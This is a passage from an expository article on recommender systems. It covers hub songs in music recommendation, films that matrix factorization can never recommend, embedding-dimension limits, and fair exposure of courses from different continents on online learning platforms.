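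Flexer and Stevens later simulated 100,000 listening sessions. Each started with a random song and continued for up to 20 songs, choosing at random from the current song's neighbours and never repeating one. The 291 hubs, 3.8% of the catalogue, took up 57% of the listening time, and one song turned up in half of all sessions. Songs on no neighbour list took up less than 2% of the time, since they could only be heard as the opening song. Real listeners don't choose at random and may avoid a song that sounds wrong, but they can only choose from the songs the player shows them.

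### A measure that reached more songs but matched them badly

Flexer and colleagues tried a second measure, which describes how loudness rises and falls in different frequency bands and so captures something closer to rhythm. They also tried mixtures of the two measures. To judge the matches, they compared each song's genre labels with those of its nearest neighbour and divided the number of shared labels by the total number of distinct labels across both songs. A song labelled rock and pop, paired with one labelled only rock, would score 50%.

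| Timbre / rhythm | Songs on at least one list | Largest connected group | Lists with the biggest hub | Genre accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 65.28% | 29.11% | 419 | 48.47% |
| 60 / 40 | 68.28% | 34.12% | 180 | 47.80% |
| 20 / 80 | 73.24% | 43.90% | 118 | 43.94% |
| 0 / 100 | 81.51% | 53.41% | 63 | 38.45% |

With the rhythm measure alone, 81.51% of songs appeared on at least one list, but genre accuracy was only two percentage points better than the 36.46% from answering "electronic and rock" for every song. Much of the wider coverage may come from poorer matching, since random lists would include nearly every song. The 60/40 mixture kept almost all the accuracy and cut the size of the biggest hub by more than half, yet it brought in only 3% more of the catalogue. Shrinking the largest hubs evidently does little for the excluded songs if the freed places go to songs that already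 appear on other lists.

Genre is a crude test of similarity, especially with six labels that the artists chose themselves, so a listener might well enjoy a match that counts as an error here.

### More variety than the front page

The player still widened what people heard. Gasser and Flexer compared download records from the six weeks before its launch in May 2008 with those from almost 11 months afterwards. The average number of different songs downloaded per day rose from 359 to 672. The median, which a few exceptional days affect less, rose from 338 to 593. People also played older songs from the archive, with the median age rising from 200 days to 476.

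There was no comparison group, so publicity around the launch and the growth of the catalogue may explain part of the increase. But the result is plausible even with a third of the songs missing. The front page had shown everyone the same few new releases, so a player that leads to 2,500 songs is a great improvement.

Flexer and colleagues also examined 134 days of listening through the player in 2009. Users played 10,099 different songs, and the catalogue had about 11,000 a year later, so almost every song got at least one play. This is probably because people could start the player from any song on the site, including ones they found in the alphabetical list. Automated programs that copy websites may also have contributed, although the researchers tried to remove them from the data.

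Even among the songs in the records, 63% had ten plays or fewer, while the top three accounted for a fifth of all 432,808 plays. The researchers didn't check whether those three were also hubs in the timbre measure. They may have been listeners' favourites, or the station may have promoted them.

### Taking places away from hubs

Mutual proximity worked best on Soundpark's data. This method treats two songs as close only if each is among the other's nearest neighbours. The simplest version takes the share of the catalogue that is farther from song A than song B is, and multiplies it by the share that is farther from B than A is.

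Mutual proximity changes the rankings without any new information about the music. Suppose a hub is closer to neglected song A than 99% of the catalogue is, but A is closer to the hub than only 60% of the catalogue is. The mutual proximity of A and the hub is 0.99 × 0.60, or 0.59. Neglected song B is slightly farther from A than the hub is, but A and B are each closer to the other than 95% of the catalogue is. Their mutual proximity is 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.90, so B now ranks above the hub among the songs most similar to A.

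In *Local and Global Scaling Reduce Hubs in Space*, Schnitzer, Flexer and colleagues (2012) applied mutual proximity to a later Soundpark catalogue of 11,229 songs, using a mix of 70% timbre and 30% rhythm. The share of songs on at least one list rose from 72.6% to 86.2%, and genre accuracy for the nearest neighbour rose from 51.9% to 54.5%. Random lists would have included 99.4% of the songs, with an accuracy of 29.0%. They also calculated that if the player picked five songs at random from the ten nearest, mutual proximity would make 93.7% of the catalogue reachable, with slightly less accurate matches.

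The earlier trade-off between reach and accuracy was therefore avoidable. Many hubs were poor matches, so replacing them improved the lists. *Using Mutual Proximity to Improve Content-Based Audio Similarity* (Schnitzer, Flexer and colleagues, 2011) had reported the same result on eight music collections, where genre accuracy rose by an average of 4.5 points as the hubs shrank.

Anti-hubs may be left out partly because they are unusual songs that nothing resembles closely enough to justify a recommendation. In nine data sets, including music and text, the 2012 study measured how often an item's label differed from that of the item whose list it was on. After rescaling, former anti-hubs were mismatched 35% of the time, compared with 28% for ordinary items. Hubs had been mismatched 46% of the time before rescaling, so the anti-hubs were still better recommendations than the items they replaced.

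Flexer and Stevens compared mutual proximity with two stricter remedies on the original 7,665 songs. The first keeps a link only if each song is among the other's five nearest. On the line of four songs, only the link between X and Y would remain, and W and Z would have no recommendations. The second keeps the first remedy's links and adds just enough to connect every song, choosing those with the smallest total distance.

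| Method | Songs on at least one list | Lists with the biggest hub | Average length of a simulated session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original player | 65.28% | 419 | 19.7 songs |
| Mutual links only | 40.43% | 5 | 2.4 songs |
| Mutual links plus connections | 100% | 145 | 4.5 songs |
| Mutual proximity | 91.62% | 30 | 19.5 songs |

Keeping only mutual links removed the hubs but excluded even more songs. Adding connections made every song reachable, but many songs then had only one link, and a listener who followed it soon reached a dead end. Mutual proximity left 641 songs off every recommendation list, but it kept five recommendations for every song and enlarged the connected core from 29% to 85% of the catalogue. Former anti-hubs make up 35% of the songs but still received only about 7% of simulated listening.

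These results come from calculations on the catalogue. In 2017, Flexer and Stevens still listed installing mutual proximity in the live player as future work, along with a survey of whether users liked it. Reducing hubs also has uses beyond fairness to artists. The 2022 paper *Defending a Music Recommender Against Hubness-Based Adversarial Attacks* used mutual proximity to protect a real music recommender against attacks that made it recommend a chosen song more often.

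### Hubs in other music collections

Longer lists don't necessarily solve the problem. *A computational study on outliers in world music* gave each of 8,200 recordings a list of 60 neighbours. If the lists had been random, every recording would have appeared on at least one, but 41% were on none, and 129 recordings were on more than 1,000 lists each. Hubs also occur in newer kinds of embedding. *Are we describing the same sound?* (2024) found them in several language models' embeddings of descriptions of piano playing, and hub reduction made the neighbour lists more even for almost all the models.

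*Audio, Lyrics, Videoclips, Interactions?* (Moscati, Escobedo and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of finding the ten most similar tracks to each track in a catalogue of 68,641, using audio, lyrics, music videos and records of who had listened to what. Some of the results are below, with hubness measured by skewness and genre match scored from 0 to 1.

| Data used | Genre match | Coverage | Hubness |
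|---|---|---|---|
| None (random lists) | 0.08 | 99.99% | 0.3 |
| Audio (timbre) | 0.16 | 89.6% | 3.6 |
| Lyrics (language model) | 0.14 | 82.4% | 13.2 |
| Video | 0.21 | 88.6% | 6.1 |
| These three combined | 0.24 | 80.8% | 10.2 |
| Listening records | 0.35 | 94.8% | 65.2 |

Lists based on listening records had by far the largest hubs and also the highest coverage apart from random lists, which surprised the researchers. Both can be true because a hub can take only one place on each list. Even a track that appeared on every list would fill only a tenth of the places, leaving the rest for other tracks.

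Part of the high coverage is an artefact of missing data. The listening records had no data for 1,586 tracks, and the researchers say the lists for these tracks were comparable to random ones. If the lists were fully random, they would contribute a little over one percentage point to the 94.8%, so the main result still holds.

A site like Soundpark, with few listeners and many unknown artists, can't count on having such records. Moscati and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of content in that situation because it improves the genre match. In the example above, however, adding lyrics and video to the audio reduced coverage from 89.6% to 80.8%, which would leave about 6,000 more tracks off every list.

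## Film recommenders in which some films can never be recommended

Soundpark's player compared songs with one another and used no information about the listener. Many film recommenders also build a profile of each viewer from their ratings, so viewers can change their suggestions by rating more films or revising old ratings. Even so, training can make a film impossible to recommend to any viewer, whatever ratings that viewer gives.

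The main evidence comes from models that researchers trained on ratings from MovieLens, an online film recommendation service and a common source of test data. The results therefore show what a common type of model does with real data, not which films the MovieLens site itself left out of its recommendations.

### Viewers and films as vectors

The models use matrix factorization to predict the missing ratings in a table with a row for every viewer and a column for every film. In the MovieLens 10M dataset, the table has 71,567 rows and 10,681 columns, and its 10 million ratings fill only about 1.3% of the cells.

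Matrix factorization gives each viewer u an embedding p_u and each film i an embedding q_i. Both are vectors, or lists, of d numbers, and d is called the dimension. The predicted rating is their dot product, p_u · q_i, which is the multiply-and-add score introduced with the bookshop. Training looks for the vectors that make this total as small as possible:

Σ (r_ui − p_u · q_i)² + λ (Σ |p_u|² + Σ |q_i|²).

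The first part adds up the squared errors on the known ratings r_ui. The second part penalises long vectors, which limits overfitting. The system then recommends the films with the highest predicted ratings among those the viewer hasn't seen.

When a viewer changes some ratings, the system can recompute that viewer's vector without changing the film vectors. Until the next retraining, the system can therefore recommend a film only if some viewer vector ranks it high enough to make the list.

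### Why a film surrounded by others never comes first

If each film is drawn as a point, a rubber band stretched around all the points encloses an area called the convex hull. Dean and colleagues proved that when the list has one slot, only the films at the corners of the hull can fill it. The same holds in any number of dimensions.

In this example, four films have two numbers each, with A at (1, 0), B at (0, 1), C at (−1, −1) and D at (0.1, 0.1). A, B and C form a triangle, and D lies inside it. The films' scores for four possible viewers follow.

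| Viewer | A | B | C | D | D's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.1 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.1 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0.2 | 3 |
| (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 | 2 | −0.2 | 2 |

D never comes first for any other viewer either, because its vector is a weighted average of the other three, with weights of 11/30 for A, 11/30 for B and 8/30 for C. For every viewer, D's score is therefore the same weighted average of the scores of A, B and C, so it can't exceed the highest of them.

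A corner film lies farther out than every other film in some direction, because it is not an average of the others. A viewer whose vector points in that direction will see it first. D does not lie farthest out in any direction. Even the viewer (1, 1), whose vector points straight at D, sees A and B first because their vectors are much longer.

With a second slot, D becomes reachable, since the viewer (1, 0) sees A and then D. D comes second for half of all possible directions of the viewer's vector. Reversing the vector reverses the whole ranking, so D can't come last, because it would then come first for the opposite vector. D is therefore always second or third, and each direction that puts it second has an opposite that puts it third.

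Many real models also add a fixed bonus to each film's score, which lets a film that everyone likes rank higher for all viewers. A film inside the hull can come first if its bonus is larger than the weighted average of the bonuses for the films around it. If D had a bonus of 0.5 and the others had none, the viewer (0.1, 0.1) would see D first, with a score of 0.52 against 0.1 for A and B.

### Auditing 10,681 films

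Dean and colleagues trained models on 90% of the MovieLens 10M ratings, then tested how many films each model could recommend. The models had between 16 and 512 dimensions and included a fixed amount for each film and each viewer.

An exact test is practical for a list with one slot but not for longer lists, because the number of conditions to check grows very quickly with each added slot. The researchers therefore used a shortcut. They treated each film's vector as if it were a viewer's and checked whether the film made that viewer's list. They also allowed for the system's removal of films the viewer had already seen. If the list has five slots, a film ranked 105th can still appear for someone who has seen 100 of the films above it.

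A film that passes the test is reachable, but a film that fails may be reachable too, so the audit gives a minimum for the number of reachable films. For example, D would fail the test for a list of two because the viewer (0.1, 0.1) ranks it third, yet the viewer (1, 0) would see it second.

With 16 dimensions, about 60% of the films passed for viewers who had seen fewer than 100 films, and roughly 4,300 failed. With 256 or 512 dimensions, about 99% passed, even with the shortest lists tested. The paper treats the 60% as the model's actual availability, but the true figure could be higher, since a film that fails may still be reachable. The 99% result is stronger evidence, because films that pass are certain to be reachable.

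The films that failed had fewer ratings and lower average ratings than those that passed, in both small and large models. Some of the films that failed may have been poor ones that few people would miss. But among films with similar numbers of ratings or similar averages, some passed and others failed, so popularity alone didn't decide which films a model could recommend.

Later research helps explain the link with popularity. *Session-based Recommender Systems* (2025) found that dot-product models favour items with long vectors and that vector length partly reflects popularity. *Rethinking Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering via Analytical Vector Decomposition* (2025) attributes this to training, which moves an item's vector towards the vectors of the users who chose it. A popular item has so many users that their average vector is close to the average for all users, and the more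 users an item has, the further its vector moves. As a result, item vectors vary mainly along a direction that corresponds to popularity.

A film with few ratings gets little of this push, and the penalty on long vectors pulls its vector towards zero. The film may then end up near the middle, surrounded by other films, as D is. But if its few viewers have unusual tastes, its vector may point in a direction that no other film's does, which could make it a corner. This would explain the overlap between the two groups, although neither paper tested this explanation on the films that failed the audit.

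### More dimensions can leave newcomers with less control

The audit assumes that a viewer's vector can be anything. Real viewers can change their vectors only by rating films, and half-star ratings between fixed limits restrict them further. Dean and colleagues showed that, if ratings could take any value, a viewer could reach any vector in a model with d dimensions by changing the ratings of d sufficiently different films. Someone who has rated fewer than d films can move their vector only in some directions.

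The researchers tested this with 100 randomly chosen viewers and the 1,000 most-rated films. Viewers with short histories could reach more of those films in the smaller models, while viewers with long histories could reach more in the larger ones. When viewers could only rate five new films and couldn't edit old ratings, they could reach more films in the smaller models. They could reach slightly more by rating five random films than by rating the five with the highest predicted ratings.

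Raising d can therefore make every film available to at least one user while making many of them harder for new users to reach. A site with mostly new users might gain less from a large model than the increase from 60% to 99% suggests.

### Equal accuracy, unequal coverage

In *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems*, Ohsaka and Togashi (2023) studied how many rankings a dot-product model can produce. With one dimension, the model represents each film and viewer as a single number. Viewers with positive numbers all get the same ranking, and viewers with negative numbers all get the reverse. In practice, one ranking puts the most popular films first and the other puts the least popular first.

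With d dimensions and n items, the number of possible top-K rankings is at most

n^min(K, 2d).

The four films in the example can be ranked in 24 orders, but the two-dimensional model can produce only the 12 in which D is second or third.

Ohsaka and Togashi use this limit to explain why small models cover less of the catalogue, but it can't be the whole explanation. The limit doesn't restrict lists of ten once d is 5 or more, because n^10 is already larger than the number of possible ordered lists of ten. The models in their film experiments had at least 64 dimensions.

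The second theorem seems more relevant. If every viewer ranks a group of popular films above a group of obscure ones, any film whose vector lies among the popular ones must also rank above the obscure ones, whether or not viewers have shown any interest in it. The region where this happens grows as either group gets larger, so a few widely shared preferences can push obscure films down everybody's list.

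The experiments used a form of matrix factorization that learns from what people liked rather than from exact ratings. On MovieLens 20M, which had 20,108 films after processing, the researchers varied the number of dimensions, d, from 64 to 4,096. The smallest models recommended the most popular films. Accuracy stopped improving at about 1,024 dimensions, and popularity bias was lowest at 512.

Larger models could also reach higher coverage and spread exposure more evenly. Some pairs of models were almost equally accurate but had very different coverage. A developer who compares only accuracy would have good reason to choose the smaller model because it takes less storage, and wouldn't notice how many films it leaves out.

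### Retraining on the model's own recommendations

Ohsaka and Togashi then simulated what happens when a system learns from responses to its own recommendations. They trained the model on half of each person's recorded likes and hid the rest. The model recommended 50 items to each person, and any hidden likes among those 50 became new training data. The researchers retrained the model and repeated the process, measuring how many hidden likes it found.

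Models with more dimensions uncovered more likes. The difference was modest per person but much larger per item. On the Million Song Dataset (41,140 songs), the 64-dimensional model collected a fair amount of data from typical listeners, but only about a small part of the catalogue.

On MovieLens, the models with 128 and 256 dimensions did worse than the 64-dimensional one in the first round but better in later rounds. Most published evaluations measure only one round, so they would have favoured the 64-dimensional model.

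In a real service, people also hear about films from friends, reviews and advertisements, and their choices give the system some data on films it never recommends. The simulation had no outside source like this, so it probably exaggerates how fast the gap grows. Its hidden likes came from real people, which makes it more realistic than a simulation with invented ones.

### Whether low dimension is really the barrier

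Two dimensions are enough to make every film reachable, even though these results suggest that low dimension causes exclusion. If all the films lay on a circle, each would be a corner of the convex hull. But with 10,681 films spaced evenly, each would come first only for viewers whose vectors pointed within a slice of 0.034 degrees, so a very small error could put a different film first.

Research on text search has examined this trade-off closely, because search engines also match embeddings with dot products. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many dimensions a system needs if some query must be able to return every possible set of k items from a catalogue of n. They required a gap of 2γ between the lowest score in the set and the highest score outside it, with all vectors of length 1. The dimension must then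 be at least

log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ),

where C(n, k) is the number of possible sets. For a million items and a gap of 0.2, this gives 52 dimensions for sets of ten, 425 for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000.

The formula gives the minimum number of dimensions, but more may be needed. For 100 items, the formula gives 4, but when the researchers optimised the vectors directly, they needed more than 18 dimensions before every pair could rank as the top two. They estimated by extrapolation that 1,024 dimensions would be enough for all pairs from about 4 million items.

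*Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) is more encouraging. It proves that if k of n items are relevant to each query, a dimension proportional to k log n is enough to separate them from the rest with nearly the largest gap possible in any number of dimensions. Growing from a million items to a billion therefore multiplies this dimension by only 1.5 if k stays the same.

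Reachability is also a much weaker requirement than that of either theorem, because a film needs to appear in only one possible list, whereas the theorems require a system that can return every relevant set. For the short lists that recommenders use, a few hundred well-chosen dimensions should therefore be enough to make every film in the catalogue reachable.

Trained models fall far short of what the geometry allows. Weller and colleagues built a test called LIMIT, with 50,000 short descriptions of what people like and questions such as "Who likes apples?", each with two correct answers. Leading embedding models struggled to place even 20% of the correct answers in their top 100. In a version with 46 descriptions, directly optimised vectors needed only 12 dimensions to solve the test, but trained models with many more dimensions still failed.

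Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, separated the two possible causes. They froze the document vectors in 20 search datasets and calculated the best possible vector for each query. On nearly all the datasets, these query vectors could retrieve at least 95% of the relevant documents. Models trained to produce query vectors rarely retrieved more than 50% and often retrieved less than 25%.

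More training didn't solve this. On one difficult group of datasets, the larger of two models retrieved 98% of the relevant documents for the questions it was trained on and 25% for new ones. Wikum and colleagues also proved that for some tasks a small network could produce perfect query vectors, but a broad class of training methods would need exponentially many steps to find that network.

None of these tests used film ratings, but they affect how the MovieLens results should be read. They suggest that a reachable film can still go unseen because the system never learns the right vectors for the right viewers. An audit like that of Dean and colleagues can't detect this problem because it supplies the ideal viewer itself.

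### Recommenders that spell out an item's code

Some newer systems generate recommendations instead of scoring the whole catalogue. Each item has a semantic ID, a short sequence of codes, and similar items often share the first codes. A generative recommender produces the next item's ID one code at a time, much as a language model produces a sentence. *IDs That Mean Something* (2026) calls generative recommendation perhaps the most prominent use of semantic IDs, and reports that Google, Kuaishou and Meta have also used them as inputs to conventional ranking models.

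The convex-hull rule doesn't apply directly to these systems, but they can miss items in another way. They use beam search, which keeps only the most promising partial IDs at each step. If the search drops the first code of a film's ID, it can't return that film, however well the rest of the ID would have matched. The early stages of a conventional recommender discard candidates in much the same way.

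*Beyond Semantic IDs* (Sun, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on a smaller MovieLens dataset with 6,040 viewers and 3,416 films. Lists of ten from a generative recommender covered 70.1% of the catalogue and left out just over 1,000 films. Random lists would have left out none. The recommender's lists of 100 covered 97.0%.

Rare items fared much worse in a second test, which used 12,101 Amazon beauty products and a different way of building the IDs. Even with 100 products on each list, the system showed only 14.0% of the rarest quarter of the catalogue, compared with 88.7% of the most popular quarter. The researchers caution that this version was less accurate than the published system it imitated, and the figures varied a lot between training runs. The large gap therefore points to a possible problem with the method, but it is not an estimate for commercial services.

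Several studies suggest that the item codes themselves contribute to the problem. According to *Echoes in Filter Bubble* (2026), the usual methods assign IDs without regard to popularity, so codes for popular and rare items compete at unpredictable points. *Bringing Reasoning to Generative Recommendation Through the Lens of Cascaded Ranking* (2026) found that popularity bias grows at each step, especially for the later codes, which capture finer distinctions.

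An item's ID can also be somewhat arbitrary. In *Understanding Semantic IDs* (2026), researchers reworded item descriptions and found that the new description still matched the right item in 99.57% of cases, but the ID changed in 38.4%. In the same study, of the correct items that looked like plausible recommendations before the beam search, only 29.9% were still candidates at the last semantic code. The researchers propose using a separate ranking of items for each user to stop the beam search from discarding promising codes.

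Shared codes should help obscure items. *Can Generative Recommendation Reach Cold Items?* (2026) explains that a system can apply what it has learned about other films with the same codes to a new film, whereas conventional matrix factorization has to learn each film's vector from that film's own ratings. The low coverage of rare beauty products shows that this help isn't always enough.

### What the remedies cost

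Adding dimensions is the most direct remedy for a matrix factorization model, and the MovieLens audit suggests that 256 can be enough. But larger vectors take more storage, and even the efficient training methods that Ohsaka and Togashi discuss include a step whose computation grows with the cube of the number of dimensions, so doubling that number makes the step require eight times as much computation.

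Adding dimensions can also reduce accuracy. In *Understanding Embedding Scaling in Collaborative Filtering*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested four models on ten datasets. On a small MovieLens dataset, the accuracy of a standard model rose as they added dimensions, then fell, rose slightly and fell again. They attribute the first fall to misleading records in the data, such as clicks that don't reflect real interest, and the last to overfitting. On data from a clothing retailer, one model's accuracy was still rising at 16,384 dimensions. They didn't measure coverage, so a developer would have to test both accuracy and coverage.

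An easier way to guarantee reachability is to give every film vector the same length. Each film then scores highest for a viewer whose vector points in the same direction, so no film lies inside the hull. In the example, D would move out to (0.71, 0.71) and come first for the viewer (1, 1). The recommender would probably lose some accuracy, because a vector's length carries useful information about how widely people like a film.

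Equal lengths also don't guarantee that a film will be recommended to any actual viewer. Sun and colleagues compared a system with equal-length item vectors to the generative recommender, using lists of 100. The equal-length system covered slightly more of the MovieLens films (97.6%) and more of the beauty products (99.9% against 96.3%), but less of a catalogue of sports products (96.9% against 99.5%).

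Lengthening the list can make more films reachable without changing the model. A second place was enough to make D reachable, and going from ten places to 100 brought in most of the films missing from the generative recommender's lists. Longer lists also help viewers. When Sun and colleagues doubled the list from 100 to 200, the share of viewers whose next film was on it rose from 66.7% to 76.3%. But few people will look through 200 films, so a film in 180th place gains very little exposure. Longer lists are more useful at an early stage, when a second model can then search them for good matches, though this takes more computing.

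Randomisation gives every film a chance regardless of its vector. One rule shows the top-ranked film most of the time and, with probability ε, picks at random from the rest. If ε is 10% and there are 10,681 films, an otherwise unreachable film has about a 1 in 107,000 chance of filling a given slot. If each of the 71,567 MovieLens viewers got one recommendation, that film would appear 0.67 times on average, and about 7,200 viewers would get a random film instead of their top-ranked one.

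*Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability* examines a gentler rule, which recommends each film with a probability proportional to e^(βs), where s is the film's score. Raising β concentrates the recommendations on the films with the highest scores. For the viewer (1, 0) in the example, raising β from 1 to 5 lowers the chance of getting D from 21% to 1% and raises the chance of getting A, the best match, from 52% to 98%. The paper argues that reachability doesn't inherently conflict with accurate predictions, but a viewer who gets D instead of A still gets a worse match. Services can limit this loss by focusing exploration on promising items that have little data, as one short-video platform did with live users.

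Developers can also change how much each record counts in training. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) tested a weighting that corrects for some items being more likely than others to appear in the data. This weighting raised coverage while maintaining or slightly improving accuracy. A more aggressive weighting raised coverage further but significantly reduced accuracy.

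## Online course platforms: little-taken courses and under-represented regions

Anyone can join a massive open online course (MOOC) over the internet. TopProRec matched students' chosen interests to course descriptions, but recommenders on MOOC platforms commonly learn from past ratings or enrolments, as film recommenders do. A course with few ratings can therefore be left out of recommendations. If a region's teachers offer few courses, or their courses attract few ratings, the whole region can lose exposure.

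Most of the evidence comes from COCO, a public dataset of 43,045 courses and 6.6 million ratings from one online course platform. Unlike most educational datasets, it records where the teachers come from.

### How few ratings lead to fewer

Boratto, Fenu and Marras (2021), in *Connecting User and Item Perspectives in Popularity Debiasing for Collaborative Recommendation*, studied 37,704 COCO learners who had each rated at least ten courses. Their 617,588 ratings covered 30,399 courses, but half went to 1,401 of them, an average of 220 each. The 25,305 least-rated courses received a quarter of the ratings, about six each.

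One of the recommenders they tested was Bayesian Personalized Ranking (BPR). For each course a learner has rated, its training program picks four unrated ones at random and adjusts the embeddings so that the rated course scores higher than each of them. Each comparison raises the rated course's score and lowers the unrated one's. With 80% of the ratings used for training, one pass through the data raises the score of an average course in the top group about 700 times and lowers it about 65 times. The score of an average course in the least-rated group is also lowered about 65 times, but raised only about 20 times.

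The pushes vary in size and depend on the learner, but the final scores still favour popular courses. When a learner had rated a moderately popular course but had not rated a very popular one, BPR scored the rated course higher only 61% of the time. The figure was 97% when the learner had rated the very popular course but not the moderately popular one.

Recommenders leave courses with low scores off their lists. Figures in *Combining Mitigation Treatments against Biases in Personalized Rankings* (Boratto, Fenu and Marras, 2021) imply that BPR's lists of ten covered only about 5% of the catalogue (about 1,500 courses). Random lists would have covered every course. NeuMF, which computes its scores with a neural network, covered about 55%.

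Courses left off the lists then get few new ratings, which completes the feedback loop. The researchers worked with stored ratings, so they didn't observe this last step.

Regions that supply few courses are at particular risk of being left out when all learners see much the same list. Suppose a region supplies 5.7% of the courses, and they are just as popular as those from other regions. A list of the 20 most popular courses would include 1.1 from that region on average, but there is a 31% chance, (1 − 0.057)^20, that it would include none, in which case no learner would see any of the region's courses.

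### What each continent supplied and received

Gómez, Shui Zhang and colleagues measured this effect for six continents in *Enabling cross-continent provider fairness in educational recommender systems* (2022). Their version of COCO had 12,472 courses and about 1.3 million ratings from 298,644 learners. They hid the most recent 20% of each learner's ratings, trained several recommenders on the rest, and generated a list of 20 courses for each learner.

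The table shows some of the results as percentages. ItemKNN recommends courses similar to those a learner already liked. Accuracy is a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the courses in the hidden ratings appear nearer the top of the list.

| Continent | Courses | Ratings | Random lists | Most popular | ItemKNN | BPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 5.7 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 4.4 |
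| Asia | 10.4 | 5.3 | 10.3 | 4.7 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Europe | 19.7 | 18.1 | 19.7 | 14.2 | 18.7 | 18.4 |
| North America | 52.7 | 58.0 | 53.0 | 71.6 | 58.4 | 58.1 |
| Oceania | 4.4 | 6.9 | 4.4 | 9.5 | 8.1 | 7.9 |
| South America | 7.0 | 6.8 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| *Accuracy* | | | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.207 | 0.140 |

Africa and South America supplied one in eight courses, but none of their courses were recommended when the recommender simply chose the most popular ones. The two personalised recommenders were much less extreme, and their recommendations roughly matched each region's share of ratings. North America got only slightly more than its share, while ItemKNN gave Africa and Asia about a quarter less than theirs.

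Asia supplied 10.4% of the courses but received only 5.3% of the ratings, so most of its loss happened before the recommender was applied. Gómez and colleagues suspect that language explains some of these differences. Oceania's courses are mostly in English and attracted more than their share of ratings, whereas courses in Spanish and Portuguese mainly attracted learners from the same country or continent. The data can't separate language from price, quality, marketing or the platform's own earlier recommendations.

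Each region's share also depends on the recommender. A basic matrix factorization model gave Africa 8.2% of the places in its lists and Oceania only 0.2%, though it was hardly more accurate than random lists.

These shares may not describe the full catalogue. Gómez and colleagues say they removed learners with fewer than three ratings, but that can't be the only reason the number of courses fell from 43,045 to 12,472, because Boratto and colleagues used a stricter filter and still had 30,399 courses.

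Continents are also broad groups, so a continent can receive its full share of exposure while most of its countries get very little. The teachers came from 74 countries, and the top 20 accounted for around 90% of the courses and ratings. *The Winner Takes it All* (2021) analysed a real platform by country and found that recommenders gave the United States more exposure than its share of the data.

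### Giving each continent its share

Gómez and colleagues wanted each continent's share of places on the recommendation lists, and its share of position-weighted exposure, to match its share of the data. They tested one version that measured the share of the data by courses and another by ratings.

Africa's course-based target is 5.69%. The 298,644 lists have 20 places each, almost 6 million in total, and with ItemKNN, African courses filled 3.72% of them. Meeting the target would take about 118,000 more places, which would raise the average number of African courses per list from 0.74 to 1.14.

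Exposure is calculated by giving place p in the list a weight of 1/log₂(p + 1), so first place counts as 1 and 20th place as 0.23. The 20 weights add up to 7.04, so a 5.69% share of exposure is 0.40 per list. If the 1.14 African courses per list were always at the bottom, they would get only 0.26, or 3.7% of the exposure. To reach 0.40, they need an average weight of 0.35, about that of sixth place.

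The re-ranking method starts with each learner's top 100 courses, of which the learner will see 20. It pairs low-ranked courses from over-represented continents in the 20 with the highest-ranked courses from under-represented continents in the other 80, and calculates how much predicted score each swap would lose. It then makes the swaps that lose the least score across all learners until every continent has its share of places. A second pass moves courses up within the lists to meet the exposure target.

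The method reached both targets almost exactly. With ItemKNN, accuracy fell from 0.207 to 0.201 (3%) for the ratings-based target and to 0.195 (6%) for the course-based one. Most of the loss came from the second pass. Gómez and colleagues call the losses negligible, although they couldn't run a statistical test because they had split the data only once, by time.

The true loss to learners could be smaller than measured, because the test counts unrated courses as irrelevant, even good ones that the learner never found. It could also be larger, because a learner who misses a suitable course may lose more than a small change in an average reflects.

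The example shows that the second pass is necessary in principle, but the paper's exposure figures are unreliable. The most-popular lists had no African courses, so Africa's exposure must have been zero. That is 4.9 percentage points below its share of ratings, but the paper reports a gap of 1.5 points.

An older method raises the scores of courses from continents not yet on a learner's list, but it narrowed the gap only a little. It favoured courses whose teachers came from several continents, so over-represented continents benefited too.

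The choice of target matters more than the small difference in accuracy. Asia would get 5.3% of the places under the ratings-based target and 10.4% under the course-based one. If Asian courses have few ratings because the platform rarely showed them, the ratings-based target makes that disadvantage permanent. But under the course-based target, a region could gain places by adding courses that nobody wants.

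Neither target guarantees a place for any particular course. The dataset has about 710 African courses, and swaps chosen to lose as little predicted relevance as possible favour those that already score well. A few dozen of them could fill most of the extra 118,000 places. Gómez and colleagues don't report how many different courses appeared, so the remedy may have helped only Africa's best-known teachers.

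### Two meanings of equal treatment

Boratto and colleagues compare individual courses instead of regions, and they define equal treatment in two ways. Item statistical parity means that every course has the same probability of being recommended to a learner who hasn't taken it. Item equal opportunity means that every course has the same true-positive rate, which is its probability of being recommended to the learners it is relevant to. They score both as 1 minus a Gini index, so 1 means perfect equality.

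The two definitions can conflict. Suppose ten learners are each shown one of two courses that nobody has taken. One, a programming course, suits eight of them, and the other, a pottery course, suits the remaining two.

| Rule | Programming / pottery: times shown | Interested learners reached | Learners with a suitable course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow interests | 8 / 2 | 8 of 8 / 2 of 2 | 10 |
| Show both equally | 5 / 5 | 5 of 8 / 2 of 2 | 7 |
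| Meet both definitions | 5 / 5 | 4 of 8 / 1 of 2 | 5 |

Following learners' interests gives both courses a true-positive rate of 100%, but it shows programming four times as often as pottery. Showing them equally means giving pottery to three people who want programming, which lowers programming's rate to 62.5%. The last rule meets both definitions by showing half the learners the wrong course, so a platform could score perfectly on both measures and still serve learners badly.

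Boratto and colleagues suggest equal probability for sensitive cases, such as recommending people or loans. Equal opportunity suits platforms that accept differences in popularity but don't want the recommender to increase them. It seems the better definition for courses, because a learner may spend weeks on a bad recommendation.

However, equal opportunity depends on knowing which courses are relevant, and the test uses later ratings as evidence of relevance. If nobody rated a course in the test period, its true-positive rate is zero divided by zero, so the measure can't assess some of the courses most likely to be missing from the lists.

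### Training that relies less on popularity

To reduce the bias, Boratto and colleagues had the model compare each rated course with unrated ones, half of them more popular than the rated course and half less popular. They also added a penalty that grows when the model's errors correlate with popularity.

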